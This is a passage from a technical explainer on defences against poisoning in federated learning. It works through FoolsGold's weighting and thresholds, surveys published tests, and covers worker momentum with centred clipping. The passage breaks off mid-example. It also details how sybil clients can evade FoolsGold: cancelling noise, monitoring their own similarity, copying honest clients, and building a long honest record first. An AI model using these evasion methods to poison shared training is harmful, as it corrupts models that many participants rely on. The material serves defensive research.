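$$cs_{ij}\leftarrow cs_{ij}\cdot\frac{v_i}{v_j}\qquad\text{if } v_j>v_i.$$

This gives $0.7\times0.7/0.98=0.5$ for C and $S_1$, and the same for C and $S_2$. When the server assesses $S_1$, the similarity between $S_1$ and C stays at 0.7 because C has the lower maximum. The similarity between $S_1$ and $S_2$ stays at 0.98 because their maxima are equal. A's similarity to C falls from 0.05 to about 0.007, but this doesn't change A's highest similarity, which is to B.

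If an honest client's highest similarity is $s$, and it is with sybils that are almost identical to each other, pardoning reduces $s$ to roughly $s^2$. A similarity of 0.7 falls to about 0.5, but 0.95 falls only to 0.90, so pardoning helps less when the client closely resembles the sybils.

FoolsGold's pardoning step does not help two honest clients that most resemble each other. If two hospitals have similar patients, the similarity between their update histories might be 0.8, the highest either has with any client. Because their maximum similarities are equal, pardoning leaves the 0.8 unchanged, and FoolsGold treats them like a pair of sybils.

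### From similarities to weights

After pardoning, the server subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1:

$$\alpha_i=1-\max_{j\neq i}cs_{ij}.$$

A and B get 0.9, C gets 0.5 and the sybils get 0.02. The server then divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one, here 0.9, so that at least one client has full weight. A and B rise to 1, C to 0.556 and the sybils to 0.022.

Fung and colleagues justify the division by assuming that at least one client is honest. They also want FoolsGold to leave training unaffected when there is no attack. If ten honest clients with IID data each have a maximum similarity of 0.9 to any other client, they all start with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, and the division restores them to 1. Sybils with a maximum similarity of 0.99 would go from 0.01 to 0.1.

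But the scale depends on whichever client is least like the others. Suppose an eleventh honest client with unusual data joins the ten and has an $\alpha$ of 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 instead of 0.1 leaves the ten at 0.11, which the next step reduces to zero, so the server would use only one of the eleven honest clients.

The next step is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, large and negative when $\alpha$ is near 0, and large and positive when it is near 1. The server computes

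$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a setting that Fung and colleagues call the confidence parameter and leave at 1 in their experiments. It then raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

The logit step removes small weights, which could otherwise add up to a large influence when there are many sybils. In the example, each sybil has a weight of 0.022 before the logit. That is harmless with two sybils, but 990 would together have the weight of about 22 full-weight clients, far more than the three honest clients combined. When Fung and colleagues switched the logit off, an attacker with 990 sybils overpowered ten honest clients and poisoned the model.

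With $\kappa=1$, C's weight is $\ln(0.556/0.444)+0.5=0.223+0.5=0.723$. The sybils get $\ln(0.0222/0.9778)+0.5=-3.28$, which is clipped to 0. A and B have $\alpha=1$, so $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ divides by zero. The preceding division always leaves some client at exactly 1, so any implementation has to handle this case and return a weight of 1.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | $\alpha_i$ | Divided by 0.9 | Logit plus 0.5 | Weight |
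|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.723 | 0.72 |
| $S_1$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.022 | −3.28 | 0 |
| $S_2$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.022 | −3.28 | 0 |

Without pardoning, C's $\alpha$ would be 0.3, or 0.333 after the division. Its logit would be $\ln 0.5+0.5=-0.19$, so its weight would be 0. If C is the only client with real 7s, the model would then have no honest source of 7s.

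Finally, the server applies the weights to the current round's updates:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Delta_{i,t}.$$

This formula takes a sum, whereas federated averaging takes an average. The weights in the example add up to 2.72, so the step is longer than an average would be, and its length changes as clients gain or lose weight. An implementer can avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights. A and B would then supply 37% of the result each and C the remaining 27%. A plain average would give the sybils 40%. The formula also omits the number of examples each client reports, which a sybil could inflate by copying its data.

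### Where the thresholds lie

At $\kappa=1$, a client's weight reaches 0 when the logit equals $-0.5$ and 1 when it equals $0.5$. Solving for $\alpha$, after the division by the largest value, gives

$$\alpha_{\text{zero}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.5}}\approx0.38,\qquad \alpha_{\text{full}}=\frac{e^{0.5}}{1+e^{0.5}}\approx0.62.$$

Only clients whose logit input is between 0.38 and 0.62 get a partial weight. Fung and colleagues chose the logit because it is steep near 0 and 1, but clipping removes those steep parts. Between the thresholds the curve is almost straight, and a line rising from 0 at 0.38 to 1 at 0.62 would give C a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.72.

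If the largest $\alpha$ is close to 1, these cut-offs mean that a client loses all its weight when its highest similarity after pardoning is above 0.62, and keeps it all when that similarity is below 0.38. For an honest client that resembles nearly identical sybils, pardoning squares the similarity. This raises the limits on its similarity before pardoning to the square roots of these figures, about 0.79 and 0.61.

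Both limits rise as the largest $\alpha$ falls. In the example, the largest $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the limits become 0.66 and 0.44 after pardoning. With ten IID clients whose highest similarity is 0.9, they become 0.96 and 0.94. FoolsGold can therefore tolerate very similar honest clients if they are all about equally similar.

The thresholds also determine how long an attack lasts before FoolsGold stops it. Two sybils whose noise is three times as long as their poisoning vector have a similarity of about $1/(1+9/T)$ after $T$ rounds. If some honest client has an $\alpha$ close to 1, the sybils keep their full weight for the first five rounds, then lose it gradually, and have none from the fifteenth round on. The number of rounds needed to stop them grows in proportion to the square of the noise's length.

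### The two versions of κ

Fung and colleagues say that $\kappa$ can be set to suit the distribution of data among the clients, but changing it moves only the upper threshold. Because $\kappa$ multiplies the whole bracket, including the 0.5, the result is zero at an $\alpha$ of 0.38 whatever $\kappa$ is.

The appendix to both versions of the paper contains bounds that imply a different formula,

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5,$$

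in which $\kappa$ moves both thresholds. The two formulas agree only when $\kappa=1$, and away from 1 they respond in opposite ways.

| $\kappa$ | Thresholds in the algorithm | Thresholds implied by the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 and 0.82 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.38 and 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.38 and 0.50 | 0.27 and 0.73 |

Raising $\kappa$ brings the thresholds closer together under the algorithm's formula but moves them apart under the appendix's. The reported experiments all use $\kappa=1$, so the mismatch does not affect them. Anyone using another value should first check which formula their code uses.

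Neither formula helps much with honest clients that have similar data. In the appendix's version, a client keeps its full weight only if its similarity is below $1/(1+e^{0.5\kappa})$, which is less than 0.5 for every positive $\kappa$. In the algorithm's version, a larger $\kappa$ raises the weights of clients with intermediate similarity but doesn't change the point at which a client loses all weight. Dividing by the largest $\alpha$ does far more than $\kappa$ to adapt FoolsGold to similar clients.

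### What the convergence argument shows

The appendix uses these thresholds to argue that training with FoolsGold converges as well as training without attackers. If every sybil's weight goes to 0 and every honest client's weight goes to 1, the model learns as if only the honest clients had taken part. The sybils' weights go to 0 if the similarity between their histories rises above the upper threshold, which is 0.62 at $\kappa=1$. (The text says the similarity must be below the threshold, but the calculation requires it to be above.) The honest clients' weights go to 1 if no two of them have a similarity above 0.38.

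These conditions state FoolsGold's starting assumption numerically. The argument does not show that real clients satisfy them. It assumes that the sybils' histories converge to a common vector, which sybils can prevent by altering their updates with vectors such as $\zeta$. It also omits the division by the largest $\alpha$, which changes both thresholds.

The stated convergence rate, with error proportional to $1/T^2$ after $T$ rounds, is also too optimistic. With noisy gradients, no method can in general do better than $1/T$, even on strongly convex losses. FoolsGold therefore has no guarantee comparable to the bounds for Krum or the median, which hold for any behaviour by a limited number of Byzantine clients, but it needs no limit on the number of sybils.

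### Running time

The server compares every pair of clients, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. Each comparison covers all the parameters under consideration, so using only the output layer avoids most of the computation in a deep network. The server has to recompute the similarities every round because the histories change. Pardoning also loops over all pairs, but it takes little computation because it handles only one number for each.

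In Fung and colleagues' prototype, FoolsGold is 150 lines of Python and took less than 1.5 seconds to run with 50 clients. When they trained the small MNIST classifier on a CPU, computing the pairwise similarities was the slowest part of FoolsGold. The time FoolsGold added was negligible when they trained a deep network for face recognition on a GPU, because the training took so long.

If computing time grows in proportion to the number of client pairs, 1,000 clients would take up to ten minutes. That estimate is probably high, because the prototype was not optimised and faster approximate methods exist for finding vectors with similar directions. The server also has to store one history per client, though for a deep network each history needs to cover only the output layer.

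## What FoolsGold catches and what it misjudges

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold by training classifiers on four datasets while an attacker ran between one and 990 sybils. They gave each class to a different honest client, so there were as many honest clients as classes.

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Honest clients | Model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10 | One layer | 3,000 |
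| VGGFace2 | Photographs of faces | 7,380 | 10 | SqueezeNet and VGGNet | 500 |
| KDDCup99 | Network traffic | 494,020 | 23 | One layer | 3,000 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,500 | 50 | One layer | 100 |

Each result is the mean of five runs with $\kappa=1$. The main runs used neither the history nor the filter on indicative features. The server compared only the current round's updates, so these results are not evidence that keeping a history helps.

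### Up to 990 sybils

Very few sybils can poison an undefended model. In the 2018 preprint, Fung and colleagues trained the MNIST classifier with ten honest clients and added sybils that held 1s labelled 7. With one sybil, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96.2%, because the sybils outweighed the only honest client with real 1s. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

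Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold against a single attacker, five sybils with one goal, and five groups of five sybils with different goals. On KDDCup99 they also ran simultaneous attacks that relabelled five kinds of malicious traffic as normal, and on MNIST they ran 990 sybils alongside ten honest clients. FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks while accuracy stayed high, and it did worst against the single attacker. The preprint adds a test of every pairing of true digit and false label on MNIST, with five sybils each time, in which the highest attack rate was 2%.

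Extra sybils gain the attacker nothing here, since each new one closely resembles the others and gets a weight of zero, but they do slow the server down. Zhang and colleagues found that FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging on a small MNIST network. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) ran out of allocated memory when they timed the pairwise comparisons in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*.

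### Comparison with Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Fung and colleagues ran the same MNIST set-up under several aggregation rules, raising the number of sybils from 0 to 9, and tested both label flipping and the white-pixel backdoor. They gave Multi-Krum the exact number of sybils as its $f$, which a real server would not know. They ran the trimmed mean twice, removing 10% of the values at each end in one run and 20% in the other.

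Under the plain average, the attack rate rose sharply once sybils outnumbered the honest clients with the targeted class, which here took two sybils. Multi-Krum did especially poorly because it removed honest clients. Their updates were far apart because they held different digits, while the sybils' updates were close together. The median and the trimmed mean worked against a few sybils but failed against more. With nine sybils among 19 clients, a 20% trimmed mean drops only three values at each end, so it could not have removed them all.

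FoolsGold kept the attack rate low even with nine sybils, and its results were almost the same whether clients sent single gradients or took several local steps. The comparison is fair to the other rules on $f$, but it gives each honest client its own digit, which favours FoolsGold and is the worst case for Multi-Krum.

FoolsGold can also stop some untargeted attacks, although it was not designed to. Zhang and colleagues averaged its accuracy on MNIST over eight attacks that tamper with updates. When clients sent single gradients and had non-IID data, FoolsGold reached 81.1%, the second best of the 17 defences, while the plain average reached 47.0%. This is probably because all the malicious clients send the same vector in several of these attacks, including "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation. When clients took several local steps per round, FoolsGold did worse than the plain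 average on non-IID data, reaching 41.5% against 56.5%.

### When clients' data overlap

The main runs don't settle whether FoolsGold still works when honest clients have similar data. Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST and VGGFace2 with ten honest clients and five sybils. A share $D$ of each honest client's data came evenly from all classes, and the rest came from one class. Sybils' data was split the same way, except that every example of class 0 was labelled 1. All of a sybil's examples were mislabelled when $D=0$, and about one in ten when $D=1$.

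The FoolsGold paper sets $D$ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 separately for honest clients and for sybils, which gives 25 combinations per dataset. It reports an attack rate below 1% for all of them, although its grid shows 1.2% for one VGGFace2 combination.

The grid gives attack rates but not accuracy, so it cannot show false positives. If FoolsGold had excluded nine of the ten honest clients, the attack rate could still have been close to zero. With $D=1$, these exclusions would be hard to detect even from the accuracy, because the one remaining client would hold examples of every class.

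In one of two related tests in the preprint, Fung and colleagues gave sybils a mixture of correct and mislabelled data, with between 20% and 80% of it poisoned, and the attack rate never exceeded 0.3%. They credit the update history for this, although their general set-up does not use it. In the other test, they varied the batch size from 1 to 100. The attack rate was at or near zero except on the Amazon reviews with a batch size of 1, where it reached 4.76%. That model has 10,000 input features, and they attribute the failure to the high variance of similarities between such long vectors.

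### Removing the history, pardoning and the logit

Fung and colleagues then switched off one part of FoolsGold at a time. They picked a different attack for each part.

| Part removed | Test | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| History | MNIST, five sybils, 80% poisoned data, batches of one image | The attack succeeds, whereas the history stops it |
| Pardoning | KDDCup99, five kinds of malicious traffic relabelled as normal | Errors rise, especially on the target class, while the attack rate stays negligible |
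| Logit | MNIST, 990 sybils against ten honest clients | The attack succeeds |

The history test is the paper's only direct evidence that the history stops an attack. The history mattered there because each sybil trained on one image per round. That image was correctly labelled one time in five, so for any two sybils, at least one trained on correct data in 36% of rounds. Even when both drew poisoned images, the images differed, so a single round was a poor guide to which clients were sybils. With batches of 50 images, FoolsGold stopped five sybils on MNIST without any history.

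Without pardoning, FoolsGold mistook an honest client for a sybil. That client held the normal traffic, and it resembled the sybils because they labelled their examples as normal. The model therefore got worse at recognising normal traffic.

Each test shows that a part of the method can matter in the situation it was designed for. The tests don't measure whether the part does harm in other situations, for example whether using the update history causes more false positives among honest clients with similar data.

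### A single attacker

FoolsGold finds attackers by their resemblance to each other, so it has no basis for identifying a lone attacker. In the five-client example from the description of the algorithm, client C, the honest client with real 7s, had a similarity of 0.7 to both sybils. Without the second sybil, C and the remaining attacker each have a highest similarity of 0.7, so pardoning does nothing. Both get an $\alpha$ of 0.3, which becomes 0.33 after the division by 0.9, and both end with a weight of 0. The server therefore removes the only honest source of 7s along with the attacker.

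If the similarity between the attacker and the honest client were 0.3, both would keep full weight and the poisoned update would go through unchanged. FoolsGold therefore either misses a single attacker or penalises an honest client along with it.

In Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold penalised an honest client on KDDCup99 because its updates resembled the single attacker's. When one client tried to plant the white-pixel backdoor on MNIST, the attack rate was 0, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model became bad at recognising 7s.

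Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum on MNIST, against five sybils and one separate attacker, who sent the vector leading straight to the poisoned model. Multi-Krum with $f=1$ did not stop the sybils, FoolsGold did not stop the separate attacker, and the two together stopped both. But the server had the right value of $f$, and the separate attacker did not try to hide. Multi-Krum with $f=1$ also discards one update every round, and when there is no separate attacker and the data are non-IID, that update may well come from an honest client.

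An attacker with many clients can be in the same position as an attacker with only one if few of them take part in each round. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and drew ten clients at random per round. At most one malicious client takes part in about 74% of such rounds. The malicious clients also held different data from one another, unlike the sybils that FoolsGold was designed for. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the server drew 30 of 3,550 clients per round. The table gives the percentage of marked test inputs on which the backdoor worked, averaged over the last 30 of 300 rounds of attack.

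| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, FoolsGold | FEMNIST, plain average | FEMNIST, FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2 | 86.5 | 65.2 | 98.3 |
| Pattern split among the attackers | 37.8 | 22.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unusual images | 46.6 | 14.5 | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9 | 100.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

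FoolsGold did clearly better than the plain average in only two of the ten cases, and one of those results is unstable. With unusual images on CIFAR-10, the backdoor peaked at 92.3% under FoolsGold, compared with 50.5% under the plain average.

Rounds with few attackers do not fully explain the gap. On FEMNIST, at least two malicious clients take part in about four rounds out of five, but each client returns so rarely that it has only two or three updates on record from the whole attack. The size of the server's steps may also explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-pattern backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack under the plain average but only 30 under FoolsGold. Dao and colleagues found elsewhere that smaller server steps make a backdoor take hold and fade more slowly.

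They also tested a cruder attack, in which all the malicious clients took part in a single round and enlarged their updates. Under FoolsGold, the backdoor worked on 100% of marked images in both datasets. On CIFAR-10, limiting the length of updates reduced this to 0%. This confirms that a server needs such a limit alongside FoolsGold.

In *decentralised learning* there is no server, and each participant combines its neighbours' models itself. In tests on CIFAR-10, Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that FoolsGold resisted sybils much better than plain averaging when a server compared everyone's updates. Without a server, its protection depended heavily on how the network was connected, since a participant with only one sybil neighbour has no second sybil to compare it with. In their own version, participants pass on the histories of more distant participants for comparison. Against this version,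 attackers with fewer sybils did better than those with many.

### Honest clients with similar data

How often FoolsGold mistakes honest clients with similar data for sybils depends partly on whether the server compares single updates or histories.

*Shielding Federated Learning* (2022), which proposes a different defence, reports that the highest cosine similarity between single honest updates fell sharply to about 0 after several rounds, even with IID data. It attributes this to honest gradients shrinking to zero as the model converges. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length, so the more exact reason is that the part of the gradient the clients share shrinks while the noise from random batches does not. This supports Fung and colleagues' claim that FoolsGold can work with IID data, as long as the server compares updates from one round at a time.

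Honest clients' histories can stay similar long after their single updates stop being similar. Suppose the shared part of each honest update is as long as the noise for 50 rounds, after which only noise is left. Two single updates have a similarity of 0.5 during those rounds and about 0 afterwards. Two histories have a similarity of 0.98 after 50 rounds and still 0.71 after 1,000, because the early shared part stays in the sum. Dividing by the largest $\alpha$ then restores honest clients' weights only if no client is much less similar to the rest.

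FoolsGold has mostly performed poorly in independent tests on IID data. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that a simple backdoor worked on 76.38% of marked CIFAR-10 images under FoolsGold, and on 68% to 77% in three further settings. Accuracy on ordinary images in those three settings stayed between 81% and 84%, so FoolsGold did little harm there but gave little protection. The paper proposes a rival defence, under which it reports that the backdoor worked on only 1.26% of images in the same CIFAR-10 test, so FoolsGold may not have been tuned as carefully as possible.

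Zhang and colleagues, who were not proposing a rival method, found that FoolsGold greatly reduced accuracy. Averaged over their data-poisoning attacks on MNIST, and compared with plain averaging, it reduced attack success from 76.7% to 47.9% but also reduced accuracy from 89.6% to 49.9%.

| Clients' training | Data | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradients | IID | 58.4% | 69.6% |
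| Single gradients | Non-IID | 21.7% | 62.4% |
| Several local steps | IID | 76.0% | 42.6% |
| Several local steps | Non-IID | 35.5% | 24.8% |

Attack success is lower on non-IID data, as expected from FoolsGold's starting assumption. Accuracy is also lower there, so similarity between honest clients cannot be the only problem. Dividing by the largest $\alpha$ is one plausible cause, since it can give one unusual client nearly all the weight. Zhang and colleagues blame settings that do not adapt to the data, and these settings made their CIFAR-10 runs of FoolsGold stop with errors.

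### Sybils that add cancelling differences

Fung and colleagues found that attackers can defeat FoolsGold on MNIST by adding differences to their updates that cancel out, such as the $+\zeta$ and $-\zeta$ of the earlier example, unless the server filters for indicative features.

Without such a filter, large differences not only hide the sybils but also make the honest clients look like the suspicious group. Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues showed this in *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, using MNIST with 40 clients and IID data. Between 4 and 20 of the clients were attackers who labelled 1s as 7s. They worked in groups of four and replaced 10% of the values in each update with noise, choosing values of little importance to the model. Within a group, two noise vectors were perpendicular and the other two were their negatives.

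Suppose the noise is three times as long as the poisoned part of the update. Two attackers with perpendicular noise have a similarity of $1/(1+9)=0.1$, and two with opposite noise have $-0.8$, so each attacker's highest similarity is 0.1 and its $\alpha$ is 0.9. If honest clients with IID data have a similarity of 0.7, their $\alpha$ is 0.3. This becomes 0.33 after the division, which gives them a weight of 0, so the server learns only from the attackers.

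Siriwardhana and colleagues repeated each attack 20 times. The attacks failed when there was little noise, and the share that succeeded rose to 100% as the noise increased. Larger groups of attackers needed less noise to succeed. Stronger noise also did damage faster. With 12 attackers, accuracy on 1s fell to zero after an average of 168 rounds at a noise scale of 80 and 36 rounds at 110.

They considered weighting parameters by importance but saw two problems. Attackers could add noise to important parameters too, though this would weaken the attack somewhat, and the server would need data to learn which parameters are important. The second problem does not apply to FoolsGold's filter, which estimates importance from the size of the model's weights.

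Their remedy detects large noise by its size. The server sorts the updates into two clusters by the average magnitude of their values and divides the larger cluster mean by the smaller. If the ratio exceeds a threshold $K$, the server drops the cluster with the larger values. Otherwise it runs FoolsGold. For noise scales from 80 to 120, this stopped every attack when $K$ was between 1 and 1.5, and failed at least 80% of the time when $K$ was 2.3. However, a threshold close to 1 is risky in normal operation. The ratio is never below 1, so a server with $K=1$ would drop honest clients even when nobody attacks.

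### Sybils that monitor their own similarity

Sybils know their own updates, so they can calculate how similar their histories are before the server does. Fung and colleagues used this to build an attack in which the sybils set a similarity limit $M$. When their similarity is above $M$, they send only noise that cancels out, and otherwise they send the poisoned update.

With two sybils on MNIST and soft feature weighting, FoolsGold detected the attack whenever $M$ was above 0.27. Below that, the sybils escaped detection but sent poisoned updates less often, so the attacker needed more sybils. If each sybil poisons one round in four, the attacker needs four sybils to match one honest client that holds the targeted class. At $M=0.01$, Fung and colleagues put the number at ten or more per such client.

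The limit of 0.27 is below the similarity of 0.38 at which a client starts to lose weight when $\kappa=1$ and the largest $\alpha$ is close to 1. A likely reason is that the sybils check their similarity before sending a poisoned update, which then raises it. They may also not know which features the server weights most.

Fung and colleagues point out that an attacker does not know how many honest clients hold the targeted class, and so cannot be sure how many sybils to create. This is weak protection where identities are easy to create, since an unsure attacker can add more sybils. The preprint suggests comparing random subsets of the histories or of the clients' contributions, so that sybils cannot predict their similarity, but reports no test of the idea.

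### An attacker that copies an honest client

The single-attacker case has an extreme form, in which the attacker sends exactly what one honest client sends. Their histories are then identical and their similarity is 1. Both have a highest similarity of 1, so the condition for pardoning, $v_j>v_i$, is false in both directions. For both clients

$$\alpha = 1-1 = 0,$$

and neither the division nor the logit can raise a weight of 0. The attacker loses one sybil and removes one honest client, with no poisoned data at all. With enough copies to match every honest client, the largest $\alpha$ is 0, and the server has to divide zero by zero.

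To copy an honest client's update exactly, the attacker must see it. Fung and colleagues' threat model rules this out, but the usual theory of Byzantine clients allows it. An approximate copy is enough, however. If some other client has an $\alpha$ close to 1, the attacker and the honest client both lose all their weight once their similarity is above 0.62. A copy with independent noise added still reaches that level when the noise is 1.25 times as long as the honest client's history.

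An attacker may be able to block an honest client without seeing its updates. When each honest client holds a different digit, a newcomer who trains on correctly labelled 3s will send updates very similar to those of the honest client with the 3s. FoolsGold then gives both a weight of 0, so no updates trained on 3s reach the model. An honest newcomer with 3s would cause the same damage.

Zhang and colleagues test an attack called Mimic, in which malicious clients all send a copy of one honest update. They report its effect only as an average over all defences, 93.7% accuracy on MNIST compared with 95.1% without an attack, so there is no separate figure for FoolsGold.

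One possible fix is to let a group of near-identical clients share the weight of one client, instead of giving each of them zero. The copied client's data would then still count. However, 990 sybils would together keep the influence of one honest client, which was enough to make an undefended model misread about a third of the 1s in the MNIST experiment.

### A long honest record

Because a long history changes direction slowly, two sybils can delay detection by behaving honestly at first.

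Suppose their honest histories are perpendicular and each has length $L$, measured in units of one poisoned update. From then on, both add the same unit vector every round, perpendicular to both histories. After $k$ rounds their similarity is

$$\cos(H_1,H_2)=\frac{k^2}{L^2+k^2}.$$

If some honest client has an $\alpha$ close to 1, the division changes nothing and each sybil's $\alpha$ is $L^2/(L^2+k^2)$. The logit of this is $2\ln(L/k)$, so with $\kappa=1$ the weight is

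$$2\ln\frac{L}{k}+0.5,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. It stays at 1 until $k=Le^{-1/4}\approx0.78L$ and reaches 0 at $k=Le^{1/4}\approx1.28L$. With $L=100$, the sybils keep full weight for about 77 rounds and lose all of it after about 128. By then, each has had the influence of about 101 poisoned updates at full weight. Two new sybils sending the same vector would have a similarity of 1 from their first round.

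A running average would limit the delay. Suppose the server multiplies each history by $\beta=0.9$ before adding the new update, and each sybil has sent honest updates of length 1 in a constant direction for a long time. After the switch to poisoned updates, the sybils begin to lose weight in the sixth round and have none from the eighth, however long they were honest. With $\beta=0.99$, they begin to lose weight after about 57 rounds and have none after about 82.

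A shorter memory also averages out less noise. With $\beta=0.9$, sybils whose noise is three times as long as their poisoned vector settle at a similarity of about 0.68 and lose all their weight. If the noise is four times as long, they settle at 0.54 and keep part of their weight indefinitely. With a plain sum, their similarity would keep rising towards 1.

The closest published test is by Dao and colleagues, although they did not design it for this purpose. They ran 300 rounds of honest training with each defence in place before their CIFAR-10 attacks began. A client drawn in one round out of ten would have sent about 30 honest updates by then, and would send about 30 more during the 300 rounds of attack. If the server kept the histories throughout and each client's honest updates all pointed the same way, malicious clients with identical poisoned updates would keep full weight for about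 23 of their 30 poisoned updates, and their weight would never reach zero. Real honest updates partly cancel, which shortens the delay. Dao and colleagues did not run FoolsGold without the honest rounds, so their results cannot separate the effect of the earlier honest updates from the effects of the malicious clients' different data and their small number in each round.

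## Worker momentum and centred clipping, step by step

FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients that look like sybils, so it can wrongly reduce an honest client's weight. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a defence that does not classify clients. Each client keeps a running average of its past gradients, called *worker momentum*, and sends this instead of a raw gradient. The server keeps only the last aggregate and uses centred clipping to limit how far each client can pull the next aggregate away from it. A malicious client therefore stays in training with limited influence, and the defence does not identify it to the operator.

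### One round of the defence

Clients train as in FedSGD, with one gradient each per round. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The server sends the model $w_t$ to all clients.
2. Each honest client $i$ computes a gradient $g_{i,t}$ on a random batch and updates its momentum, $m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.
3. Honest clients send their momentum. Malicious clients send whatever they like.
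4. The server measures each client's difference from the last aggregate, shortens any difference longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$, and adds the average of the results to the last aggregate.
5. This gives the new aggregate $\hat m_t$. The server updates the model, $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\hat m_t$, and keeps $\hat m_t$ for the next round.

For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters, the server has to store 6.7 megabytes between rounds, however many clients take part. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum and FoolsGold compare every pair of clients.

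### What momentum does to noise and to a steady shift

If a client's momentum starts at zero, after $t$ rounds it is

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\beta^k g_{i,t-k},$$

so a gradient that is $k$ rounds old has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$. Suppose that the noise in each round is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$. The variances add up with squared weights, and over a long run this gives

$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^{2k}=\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}\,\sigma^2=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 .$$

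Because the weights sum to 1, a shift that is the same in every round keeps its full size, while the noise shrinks. The table shows this for the malicious client that adds $0.3\sigma$ to each of its gradients.

| $\beta$ | Standard deviation of the noise | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sigma$ | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | $0.58\sigma$ | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | $0.23\sigma$ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | $0.07\sigma$ | 4.2 |

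The shift takes several hundred rounds to reach 4.2 standard deviations. After 100 rounds with $\beta=0.99$, the weights sum to only 0.63 and the shift is about 2.9 standard deviations, close to the 3 that a plain average over 100 rounds would give.

These figures are for a malicious client that follows the protocol apart from its shifted gradients. A better attacker skips the momentum calculation and sends the honest clients' average plus a shift just small enough to hide among them. Momentum still helps, because it brings the honest clients' vectors closer together, so the shift has to be smaller. When 5 of 25 clients each add $0.3\sigma$ to raw gradients, the shifts in the plain average add up to $60\sigma$ over 1,000 rounds, against noise of about $6\sigma$. If those five clients must keep their shift to 0.3 standard deviations of the momentum with $\beta=0.99$, the total is about $4\sigma$,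 and the accumulated noise is still about $6\sigma$.

A drawback of momentum is that it mixes in gradients from older models. The average age of the gradients is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ rounds, which is 9 rounds at $\beta=0.9$ and 99 at $\beta=0.99$. If the model changes quickly, momentum with a high $\beta$ is a poor estimate of the current gradient, so a higher $\beta$ calls for a lower learning rate.

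Averaging also reduces only the noise from random batches. In *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the bound on how far honest momenta drift apart includes a noise variance term, which shrinks by the factor $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, and a term from differences between clients' data, which does not depend on $\beta$.

### Why the clients have to do the averaging

If the server takes a plain average, momentum gives exactly the same result whether the clients or the server apply it, because averaging over clients and averaging over time can be done in either order. With the median or Krum, the order matters. If the server takes the median of the raw gradients each round and then averages the medians over time, attackers can hide a shift in each round's noise before the averaging reduces that noise, and the averaging preserves the shift.

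El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) first showed the benefit of moving momentum to the clients in experiments, in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They argued that the usual robust rules fail because the gradients' noise is too large relative to the gradient, as measured by the ratio of the noise variance to the squared length of the gradient. Their version of momentum increases the noise but reduces this ratio. For the common form of momentum that omits the factor $1-\beta$, with $\beta=0.9$ and a steady gradient, the noise variance grows about 5-fold and the squared length of the gradient 100-fold, so the ratio falls 19-fold.

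They tested 736 training configurations five times each, using six defences and two attacks, "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum consistently raised it, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. Momentum did not protect every defence against every attack, however. Karimireddy and colleagues, working independently, added a proof of convergence.

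### How centred clipping limits a client

Call the reference point $v$. One pass of centred clipping replaces it with

$$v' = v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

The factor $\min(\cdot)$ is 1 when a client's update is within distance $\tau$ of the reference point, so the server uses that update as it is. For an update further away, the factor shortens its difference from the reference point to length $\tau$ and keeps the direction of that difference.

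Here is one pass with five clients, the reference point $(1,0)$ and $\tau=1$.

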